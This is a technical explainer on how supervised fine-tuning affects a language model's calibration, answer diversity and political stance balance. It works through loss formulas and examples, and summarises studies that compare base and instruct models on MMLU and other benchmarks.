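# How supervised fine-tuning changes what a pretrained language model says by default

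## Base models, supervised fine-tuning and three meanings of neutrality

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in making an AI assistant. Developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it on example instructions paired with good answers until it follows instructions. This training can also change how confident the model is, how much its answers vary between attempts, and which side it takes on a disputed question when nobody asked it to take one. To tell whether the training caused any of these changes, one has to know how the model behaved before SFT.

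### The base model

Before SFT comes pretraining, and the product of pretraining alone is what researchers call a base model. Pretraining software cuts an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model so that it predicts each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives the loss, the number that training pushes down, as

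$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The formula does not measure truth or helpfulness. A base model is therefore a conditional distribution that, for any opening, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Software generates text by drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and drawing again, so two runs on the same opening can produce quite different text.

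A base model's probabilities come from its training corpus. As Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers, patterns that are over-represented in the training text are over-represented in the output, and rare ones stay rare. Most of that text is web pages. Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens, takes 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. Web pages contain opinions as well as facts, and the model learns how common each opinion is. If most forum posts that open with a complaint about rent go on to demand rent control, a base model trained on enough of them will respond to a similar opening by putting most of its probability on that demand and less on objections to it. A model's prior is the distribution of answers it gives to a prompt that, like this one, does not settle the answer.

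In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, correctly continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then moves on to John McCain and some dated government announcements, and trails off in an encyclopedia entry about the calendar year 2009. Its output could plausibly have come from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, answers "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

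### What SFT does

Each training example in SFT consists of an instruction $I$ and an answer $C$. Developers wrap the two in a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, and then go on with next-token training. In Shi's notation the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(C_j \mid I_1, \dots, I_m, C_1, \dots, C_{j-1})$$

which is the negative log-likelihood of the answer given the instruction. Take an answer of three tokens, to which the model currently gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, is 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the product rises.

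This is the pretraining loss, except that the sum runs over only the answer. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes this change as masking. The instruction stays in the context, but errors in predicting it do not count. Masking is common but not universal. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which documents an open multilingual model, notes that developers may compute the loss on both parts, and Shi found that counting the instruction tokens too helps most when instructions are long, answers are short and examples are few. Either way, the only answers included in the loss are those in the dataset, so if a question has ten equally good answers and the dataset contains one, the formula leaves out the other nine.

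So much depends on who wrote $C$. Sometimes people did, either specifically for fine-tuning or years earlier, in language-processing datasets that developers now convert into instructions with templates. Logged chats are a mixed case, since a user wrote the prompt and the assistant wrote the answer. Often another language model, called the teacher model, wrote all the answers. The Lucie developers released two versions of their model, one tuned only on human-produced data and the other on a mixture of templated data and synthetic instructions from ChatGPT. The human-data version did worse on certain benchmarks, but they published it to show that developers can tune a model without relying on another company's model. The amount of data also varies widely. Shi contrasts LIMA, a curated set of about a thousand prompts, with Flan V2, which has more than a million question-answer pairs.

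### What comes after SFT

SFT is usually the first stage of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. *Command A* and the more recent *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both describe it as the first stage. For SFT, Nemotron-Cascade 2's developers ran about one and a half passes over data that ranged from mathematics and coding to role-playing and safety.

Next comes preference optimization, in which the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, a separate reward model learns from such pairs to score answers, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards answers with high scores. Shi writes the objective of that last step as

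$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL term measures how far $\pi$'s distribution has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$'s, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly, but it also measures change against a reference copy. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic.

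Lambert contrasts the stages by what the model learns from. SFT trains the model token by token towards one particular response, while preference training works on whole responses and also supplies examples of what to avoid. The later stages start from the SFT model and the KL term keeps them near it, so a change that SFT made to the prior can survive them. They can also undo or enlarge that change.

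### No agreed meaning of "neutral"

People who worry about side effects of this kind often say they want a neutral assistant, but the word has no settled technical meaning. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that strict neutrality is impossible even in theory, because a moderate position is still a position and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They propose eight approximations, each with a formal definition. These can call for very different outputs. Under refusal, the output is empty, while under what they call reasonable pluralism, it contains every reasonable viewpoint.

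Others have proposed defining neutrality by a procedure or by people's approval. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that neutrality "does not admit a single scalar definition" and treats it as a property of the prompt and response together. Its experts settled on a flowchart that sorts a prompt by type, applies the editorial rules for that type and ends in a yes-or-no verdict of "approximate neutrality". In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with the responses for which nobody could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. They define the neutral response as the one in that set whose approval is most nearly equal between the sides. They had 7,434 people in the United States rate answers on 20 contested issues. The answer that came out best most often was a short one with a paragraph for each side, and its approval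 differed between the sides by less than 5% on average.

These definitions conflict over refusal. Fisher and colleagues treat it as one way of approximating neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal with no slant can still fail to win approval, and so fail their test. For studying SFT, it is more useful to measure calibration, coverage and stance balance separately than to use the single word "neutrality".

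### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it answers a hundred trivia questions with 80% confidence each, about eighty of the answers should be right. The confidence may be explicit, as in "I am 80% sure", or implicit in the probability the model assigns to its answer. Base models tend to be well calibrated because of the pretraining loss.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets it out, computes

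$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, |\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average confidence there. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. There is one bin with anything in it, the gap is |0.7 − 0.9|, and the ECE is 0.2. Add ten answers at 60% confidence, six of them right. The new bin has no gap, each bin has half the weight, and the ECE falls to 0.1, although the model is exactly as overconfident on the first ten as it was before. A low ECE does not mean a knowledgeable model either. One that gave every answer 50% confidence and got half of them right would score a perfect 0.

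### Coverage and entropy

Coverage is how much of the range of acceptable answers a model produces when someone samples it repeatedly. For example, there are hundreds of acceptable names for a cat, so a model that suggests "Luna" 97 times out of 100 has low coverage, even though each answer is fine on its own.

Entropy gives a number for the spread. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, then

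$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Four equally likely names give an entropy of 2 bits. If one name has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Entropy is only a stand-in for coverage, because a model that printed random letters would have very high entropy and cover nothing. Coverage can also be measured within a single response. Stray and colleagues describe Poole-Dayan and colleagues' OvertonScore, the share of the perspectives in mainstream debate that one response includes. A model might score well on that and still give the same comprehensive answer every time.

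### Stance balance

A model's stance distribution on a topic is the percentage of its answers that are supportive, opposed and neutral. For example, if we ask a model 100 times whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and 40 answers support the ban, 38 oppose it and 22 take no side, support and opposition are nearly even. If 70 support it and 10 oppose it, the model leans towards the ban by 60 points. A model has stance balance if it has no consistent lean of this kind. Calling a lean left or right also requires deciding which answer on each issue counts as left and which as right. Stray and colleagues avoided that decision by sorting their participants as for or against each policy.

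A model can have one of the three properties without the others. The models in this table are invented, and the topic is again the car ban.

| Model | Support / oppose / neutral (%) | Lean (points) | Entropy of stances (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines to take a side | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives one stock argument for or one against, at random | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a lopsided corpus | 70 / 20 / 10 | 50 | 1.16 |

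The model that always declines has perfect balance and very low coverage: however often one asks, the arguments for and against never appear. The copying model has the widest spread and the strongest lean. It is faithful to its corpus, which is a kind of accuracy, but few people would call it neutral, and Stray and colleagues note that nobody has argued that the distribution of human opinion is neutral in itself. (Surveys of real base models have tended to place them near the political centre, so the lopsided case should not pass for the typical one.)

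Calibration is not in the table because measuring it requires questions with a right answer, and a policy question such as whether to ban cars doesn't have one. A model could have an ECE of 0 on factual questions and still lean strongly to one side on every policy question, so an experiment on how SFT affects confidence is not evidence about how it affects stance.

### Which stage caused the change

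Released assistants, or instruct models, have usually been through several stages of post-training, so a difference between an instruct model and its base model can't be attributed to SFT without further evidence. Tülu 3 405B had SFT, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the contrast in the example about the president reflects all three stages together. Stray and colleagues found that the default answers of the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models they tested won more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not. They were not trying to identify which stage of training produced the lean, and their study's design could not have shown it.

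When developers publish intermediate versions of a model, researchers can measure the effect of each training stage separately. The developers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, released the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, and the final model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used all four to study function vectors, patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a model and add back in to make it perform a task. Vectors taken from instructions became more effective in both the SFT and DPO stages, and the final round of reinforcement learning made little difference. Comparing only the base and final models would not have shown how much of the gain came from SFT and how much from DPO.

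Comparing a base model with its SFT version does not fully isolate the effects of SFT. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, describes mid-training, a second phase of pretraining that some developers add, on a smaller and typically domain-specific body of text. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* credits mid-training and better data mixtures with making base models more flexible, so some of what looks like the effect of post-training may already be present in the base model. SFT can also introduce a lean that originated in another model's training. For example, a developer who runs SFT on answers from ChatGPT is copying the results of ChatGPT's own preference training.

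A careless comparison can also change both the model and the input, because a base model usually gets plain text and an assistant gets its chat template. The template can have a large effect on behavior. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, an empty block of thinking markers is enough to switch the model into its non-thinking mode.

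## What the training loss predicts

Pretraining and SFT minimize the same loss, so an explanation of why that loss gives base models good calibration should also help predict when SFT will damage that calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers such an explanation, partly as theorems and partly as conjecture. The paper is mainly about base models and leaves most of the consequences for SFT unexplored.

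### Confidence in a meaning

For a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer's letter. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the model can word the same answer in several ways. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the probability of any one of these strings is a poor estimate of the probability that the model answers Paris.

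Nakkiran and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning. A function $B$ assigns each possible answer $z$ to a question $x$ to one of $K$ groups, and the probability of a group is the total probability of the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

In practice, researchers sample 50 answers to a question and group them by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the largest group's share of the answers, so if 35 of them mean Paris, it is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest group is the right answer.

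This definition covers only the largest group. A model could meet it and still have the wrong proportions among its less common answers, so semantic calibration doesn't guarantee coverage. A stricter version would require the right probability for every group, but the paper treats that as too much to expect of a real model when there are many groups.

### Why a miscalibrated model has room to improve

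Suppose that on questions where a model gives its top answer 70% of the probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could be improved by scaling down the strings that express the top answer until they total 60%, and scaling up all other strings to total 40%. Counting only whether the right answer is the top one, the average loss on these questions would fall from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696, to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.673. The loss on the full text would fall by the same 0.023, because the relative probabilities of strings within each group don't change.

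Such a rule multiplies the probability of each string by $e^{w(z)}$ and then rescales so that the total is 1. The exponent $w(z)$ equals $\tau(c)$ for strings in the top group and zero for all others, where $\tau(c)$ depends only on the model's confidence $c$. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. A model is locally loss-optimal for these rules if none of them lowers its expected loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. They use the slope of the loss as a rule begins to take effect, which is the average of confidence minus correctness, weighted by $\tau$. If this slope is zero for every $\tau$, confidence must equal accuracy at every level of confidence. A zero slope also means that the model is already at the minimum, because the loss is convex in the size of the change. They also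 prove that if these rules can lower a model's loss only slightly, its calibration error is small. This part of the argument holds for any model, any grouping and any distribution of questions and answers.

To apply the theorem to a real base model, we have to assume that pretraining has used up every easy improvement, meaning that if the model could readily learn a change that lowers its test loss, it has already learned it. The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studied classifiers. A proper loss is one that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities, and the loss used in pretraining and SFT is proper. That alone guarantees calibration only for a perfect predictor, which no real network is. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a much weaker condition is enough, namely that no simple,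 smooth adjustment of the predictions can lower the loss by much, and they considered it plausible that well-trained networks meet it.

### Why the model must be able to predict its own answer

A rule that scales down Paris-type answers is simple to state for whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. It has to begin adjusting at the first token, before there is any answer to group. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what the adjustment looks like at each position:

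$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \left[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\, g_i\,\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the answer ends up in the top group if $z_i$ is the next token. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is about 0.64. If the answer opens with "Paris", it will almost certainly land in the Paris group, so that token's probability is multiplied by 0.64. An opening "The" might lead to the Paris group 70% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.75, and "Rome" has a factor of 1.

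So the model can make the correction only if it has usable information about the probability that each opening leads to the answer the model is most likely to give. It does not need to know whether that answer is correct. The paper proves that a small circuit on top of a model with this information could compute the corrected probabilities, but acknowledges that it does not prove training would find the circuit. The full claim is that a base model will be calibrated whenever it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. This remains a conjecture, with one step proved and partial support for the others.

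The conjecture also explains why chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, might spoil calibration. On a hard maths problem, the model generally cannot predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

### Tests on base and instruct models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They put five solved examples in each prompt and had the models answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after chain-of-thought reasoning. They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and measured calibration error with SmoothECE,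 a variant of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models did not have lower calibration error. This fits the theory, since a weak model can still predict accurately how scattered its own answers are.

Instruct models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.03 for phrases and 0.02 for sentences, while the post-trained version had errors of 0.95 and 0.50. An error of 0.95 means nearly all the probability was on one answer, and that answer was nearly always wrong. Some models, especially Qwen's, reasoned at length even when the prompt asked for a bare answer. The researchers discarded those replies, which may have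 contributed to this extreme result.

With chain of thought, base models became underconfident on the maths problems. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it was a weak plurality because many chains of reasoning reached other answers. Instruct models using chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

The researchers also tested the conjectured mechanism more directly with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K training question from five Qwen2.5 base models in each of the three styles. They then trained the added weights so that each model gave its final answer immediately, with each answer as likely as it was in the samples. For chain of thought, the adapted model had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning.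 They measured success by the KL divergence between the adapted and original models' distributions of final answers on 2,000 held-out questions. Where the divergence was small, the original model was well calibrated. The cases with high divergence and high calibration error were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences.

This test is good because it doesn't need correct answers to predict calibration. But it has only 15 data points, from one model family and one dataset. Much of the pattern is a difference between reasoning and answering directly, which something else about long reasoning could also produce.

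### What the tests show for SFT alone

The 2025 abstract attributes the damage to calibration in instruct models to "RL instruction-tuning". The theorem gives no reason to expect calibration from reinforcement learning or DPO, because neither uses a proper loss on the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues do predict calibration from SFT, as they do from pretraining.

Their evidence for that split comes from one base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and two models fine-tuned from it: zephyr-7b-sft-full, which had only SFT, and zephyr-7b-dpo-full, which had SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT and base models were "better calibrated". They do not discuss whether the SFT model was worse than the base model, the comparison that matters most here. They also list SFT and DPO versions of Nous-Hermes-2-Mixtral but do not discuss that pair separately.

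None of the models in the study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning and the other instruct models are finished releases. In their ICLR abstract, Nakkiran and colleagues instead write that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration. That wording fits the mixed set of released models better, but readers could take it to include SFT. According to the theory, SFT should not harm calibration under the right conditions, and the Zephyr comparison does not show that it does.

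*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Amazon, supports the ordering. It reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models extremely overconfident, while SFT gave substantially better calibration, even when the test data differed from the training data. But a model can be better calibrated than one trained with reinforcement learning and still be much worse calibrated than the base model.

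### The same loss on different answers

The theorem concerns calibration against the answers used to compute the loss. In pretraining, those are continuations that people wrote, but in SFT they are answers that a developer chose to include, and how the developer chooses them can completely change the result.

Suppose a base model splits its answers to a certain kind of factual question 60/25/15 between A, B and C, where A stands for its favourite answer to each question. Suppose also that these proportions are accurate: over many such questions, the favourite is right 60% of the time, the second choice 25% and the third 15%. If the instruction data contain the three answers with frequencies $d_k$, and the model gives them probabilities $q_k$, the average loss is

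$$L(q) = -\sum_k d_k \ln q_k = H(d) + \mathrm{KL}(d \,\|\, q)$$

with the entropy $H(d)$ in natural-log units. Training cannot alter $H(d)$, which depends only on the data. The KL term is zero when $q = d$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model copies the frequencies in the data.

If the developer samples answers in the proportions 60/25/15, the model already minimises the loss, at about 0.94, so training should not shift its probabilities. If every example contains the favourite, the loss reduces to $-\ln q_A$, which reaches zero at 100/0/0. The model then assigns 100% probability to an answer that is still right only 60% of the time.

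| Answers in the instruction data | Best fit for A / B / C (%) | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled in the base model's proportions | 60 / 25 / 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Always the base model's favourite | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Always the correct answer | 60 / 25 / 15 | 60 | 60 |

The last row assumes that the model cannot predict from the question when its most likely answer is wrong. Each question has only one correct answer, but across the examples that answer is A in 60% of cases, B in 25% and C in 15%, so the best the model can do on new questions is to keep its old proportions. If it could learn to distinguish these questions, its confidence and accuracy would rise together. A single answer per question is therefore not a problem in itself, as long as the answers are correct and the model does not memorize them.

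Fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers can make the student overconfident. If the teacher always gives its most likely answer and is right 80% of the time, a student that learned to predict the teacher perfectly would be 100% confident and 80% accurate. The student would still be perfectly calibrated with respect to its training data, because the loss measures how well it predicts the teacher's answers, not whether those answers are correct.

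The LoRA experiment is in effect an SFT run of the kind in the table's first row, since the researchers trained on 50 sampled answers per question for one pass through the data. On held-out questions, the direct-answer models mostly reproduced the original distribution closely. This is some evidence that SFT can preserve a spread of answers when the data contain one, though ordinary instruction data rarely include 50 sampled answers to the same question.

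The same arithmetic applies if A, B and C are support, opposition and neutrality on a policy, although there is no accuracy to compare with. Training only on supportive answers would drive 60/25/15 towards 100/0/0, and the lean, which is the gap between support and opposition, would grow from 35 points towards 100. Training only on neutral answers would remove the lean, but it would also drive out the supportive and opposing answers. The loss predicts that the model will move towards the stances in the data, so we have to examine the data to know which way it will move.

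### How repetition produces overconfidence

The optimum is where training would end up if it ran for long enough. How the model gets there depends on the gradient. A model computes its probabilities from logits, one raw score $z_k$ for each possible token, by $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With a target distribution $Q$, the gradient of the loss on each logit is the probability minus the target:

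$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) use this formula to show that, at each position, standard SFT pushes a model towards a target probability of 1 for the token in the data and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. A good alternative that the data omit gets the same target as a nonsense word. They argue that the token in the data is rarely the only valid continuation, and that fitting it so strictly can cause overconfidence.

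Suppose a model gives the single tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the data contain A. The gradients of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises A's logit and lowers the other two. The table shows the effect of repeating this example and updating the logits directly with a step size of 1.

| Steps on answer A | A / B / C (%) | Entropy (bits) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
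|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 25 / 15 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 73 / 16 / 11 | 1.1 | 13 |
| 2 | 81 / 11 / 8 | 0.9 | 21 |
| 5 | 89 / 6 / 5 | 0.6 | 29 |
| 10 | 94 / 3 / 3 | 0.4 | 34 |

The last column assumes that the same sharpening carries over to new questions, where A is still right 60% of the time. Real training changes the parameters that produce the logits, so the speed will differ, but the direction is the same. The gradient shrinks as the probability of A approaches 100%, but it never quite reaches zero.

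When the answers appear in the proportions 60/25/15, the pushes cancel, because six examples in ten push A's logit up by 0.4 and the other four push it down by 0.6. But they cancel across different questions, and only while the model treats those questions alike. On the first pass it mostly has to, because every prompt is new. On later passes each prompt returns with the same answer, and a large model can begin to memorize the pairs. The training loss is then lowest when the model puts 100% on whichever answer the data contain for each prompt, even if the developer sampled those answers in perfect proportion.

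If the model has sharpened to 94/3/3 on new questions, its loss on those questions has risen from 0.94 to about 1.43. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this, because the model's most probable answers, and therefore its accuracy, haven't changed. Nakkiran and colleagues use a similar point to explain why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident when base language models are not. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often continue for as long as the error rate is falling. SFT is more like training those classifiers than like pretraining when developers run it for several epochs on a small dataset and pick the final version by benchmark accuracy.

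The target can also be changed. Xie and colleagues write it as a mixture,

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

in which $\delta_y$ puts everything on the token in the data, $\tilde\pi$ is a distribution over alternatives and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Standard SFT has $\gamma = 1$. Label smoothing spreads the remainder evenly, and losses designed to preserve variety use it in other ways.

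### Predictions that data can test

If this account is right, SFT's effect on calibration should depend heavily on how developers chose the answers. Answers sampled from a well-calibrated distribution should do little harm, and so should verified answers seen once. Always including one favourite answer should make a model overconfident and reduce its coverage. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) gives some indication that the target matters. It describes fine-tuning 12 models for probabilistic calibration, with soft targets (a distribution over answers) and hard targets (single answers). Most of the models then spread their multiple-choice answers more evenly over the answer positions. The improvement was significant for four models with soft targets, but soft-target training also made seven models less likely to produce a valid multiple-choice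 answer.

More epochs on the same answers should also increase overconfidence, even after accuracy has stopped improving. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through SFT and found that the average log-probability of their tokens rose with more epochs. Between the first and tenth epochs on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, confidence scores based on those probabilities were more likely to become too high relative to answer quality than too low, as expected from the gradient. Scores based on the consistency of a model's outputs tended towards underconfidence instead, so a test of this prediction has to specify which kind of confidence it measures. Semantic confidence is estimated from repeated sampling, so a rise in token probabilities is only indirect evidence about it.

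Calibration should also get worse as test prompts become less like the training prompts. Strictly, the theory applies only when a model is tested on the distribution it was trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining corpora are broad enough for base models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary test sets, and they name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. Instruction data are far narrower. If SFT on chat conversations that include no medical questions shifts a model's confidence on medical questions, the loss does not correct the shift. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) similarly explains miscalibration after SFT by treating the instruction data as in-distribution and the test set as out-of-distribution. It suggests fine-tuning may contribute by making the model's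 internal representations of different inputs less diverse. To test the prediction, one could measure an SFT model's calibration on held-out prompts from its instruction data and on progressively less similar prompts, with the base model's calibration error on each set as the baseline.

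## Confidence in released base and instruct models compared

The simplest way to look for a change in confidence is to give the same questions to a released base model and to the assistant made from it. Kadavath and colleagues did this in a side experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked "very miscalibrated", though a single adjustment to its probabilities largely fixed the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gives calibration before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Both comparisons cover all of post-training, so neither isolates the effect of SFT.

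### Six pairs on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and tested each base model on plain text, its instruct version on the same plain text, and the instruct version again with its template. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and they measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters.

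ECE rose in all six pairs when they replaced the base model with the instruct model, and rose again when they added the template. On average it went from 0.06 to 0.19 to 0.22, while accuracy went from 68% to 72% to 73%. About five-sixths of the increase therefore came from the change in the model's weights. The pairs differed enormously, though, as these two show:

| Model | Set-up | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
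|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0 | 0.057 |
| | Instruct, plain text | 78.6 | 0.080 |
| | Instruct, chat template | 79.3 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5 | 0.062 |
| | Instruct, plain text | 57.0 | 0.384 |
| | Instruct, chat template | 58.1 | 0.421 |

The Gemma assistant is close to the worst possible case. A model completely certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but such a model would then score only 0.21, so the published figures seem to cover just the chosen answer.) ECE rose less in the larger model of each family, but size doesn't fully explain the differences, since ECE rose more in Gemma 3 27B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

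### Asking the model how sure it is

Most users see what a model writes but never its token probabilities, so it matters whether its stated confidence is better calibrated. Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities. They compared two measures of confidence in the same assistant, which leaves open whether the assistant's stated confidence is better calibrated than its base model's would be.

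Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this in three ways. They showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "true", or they asked for a percentage, or for a level on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs.

| Method | Base | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat template | Template, with the answer in the user's turn |
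|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The instruct models did worse than their base models by all three methods. The base models were also poor at putting their confidence into words, far worse than their letter probabilities would suggest. The errors are this large partly because the models were asked about each of the four options in turn. A model that gave 96% confidence for every option would have an ECE of 0.71, because only one option in four is right. The Gemma 3 4B instruct model had this same ECE when it gave its confidence as a percentage.

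Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, got a different result. They compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The instruct model was worse calibrated in all nine comparisons when they measured confidence by answer likelihoods, but better calibrated in six of the nine when they asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

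The two studies' results are compatible because the researchers asked about different answers. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right. Base Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the easy science questions in ARC-Easy right, but its stated confidence averaged only 49%. The instruct version was equally accurate and its stated confidence averaged 90%, so ECE on stated confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The instruct version's stated confidence stayed near 90% on all three benchmarks, even though its accuracy varied. On MMLU, its stated confidence averaged 92% but only 68% of its answers were right, and its ECE was higher than the base model's. A general rise in stated confidence therefore improves calibration on easy questions but worsens it on hard ones, and it does the most harm in a test like Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues', where three-quarters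 of the answers are wrong.

### Confidence in its own answers

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that varied who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer to a question either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident, depending on the method, when the answer was in their own turn. Their confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but it added up to 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's.

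Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The effect also appeared on maths problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where it was 8 to 22 points. However, the percentage and verbal-scale prompts asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" when it was in the user's, and this difference in wording may account for some of the gap.

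Moving the answer to the user's turn is an easy fix, and on the verbal scale it brought average ECE below the base models'. It is less clear whether post-training created the bias, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not run the experiment on base models. Base models might also assign higher confidence to an answer from their own side of a written dialogue.

### Higher confidence at the same accuracy

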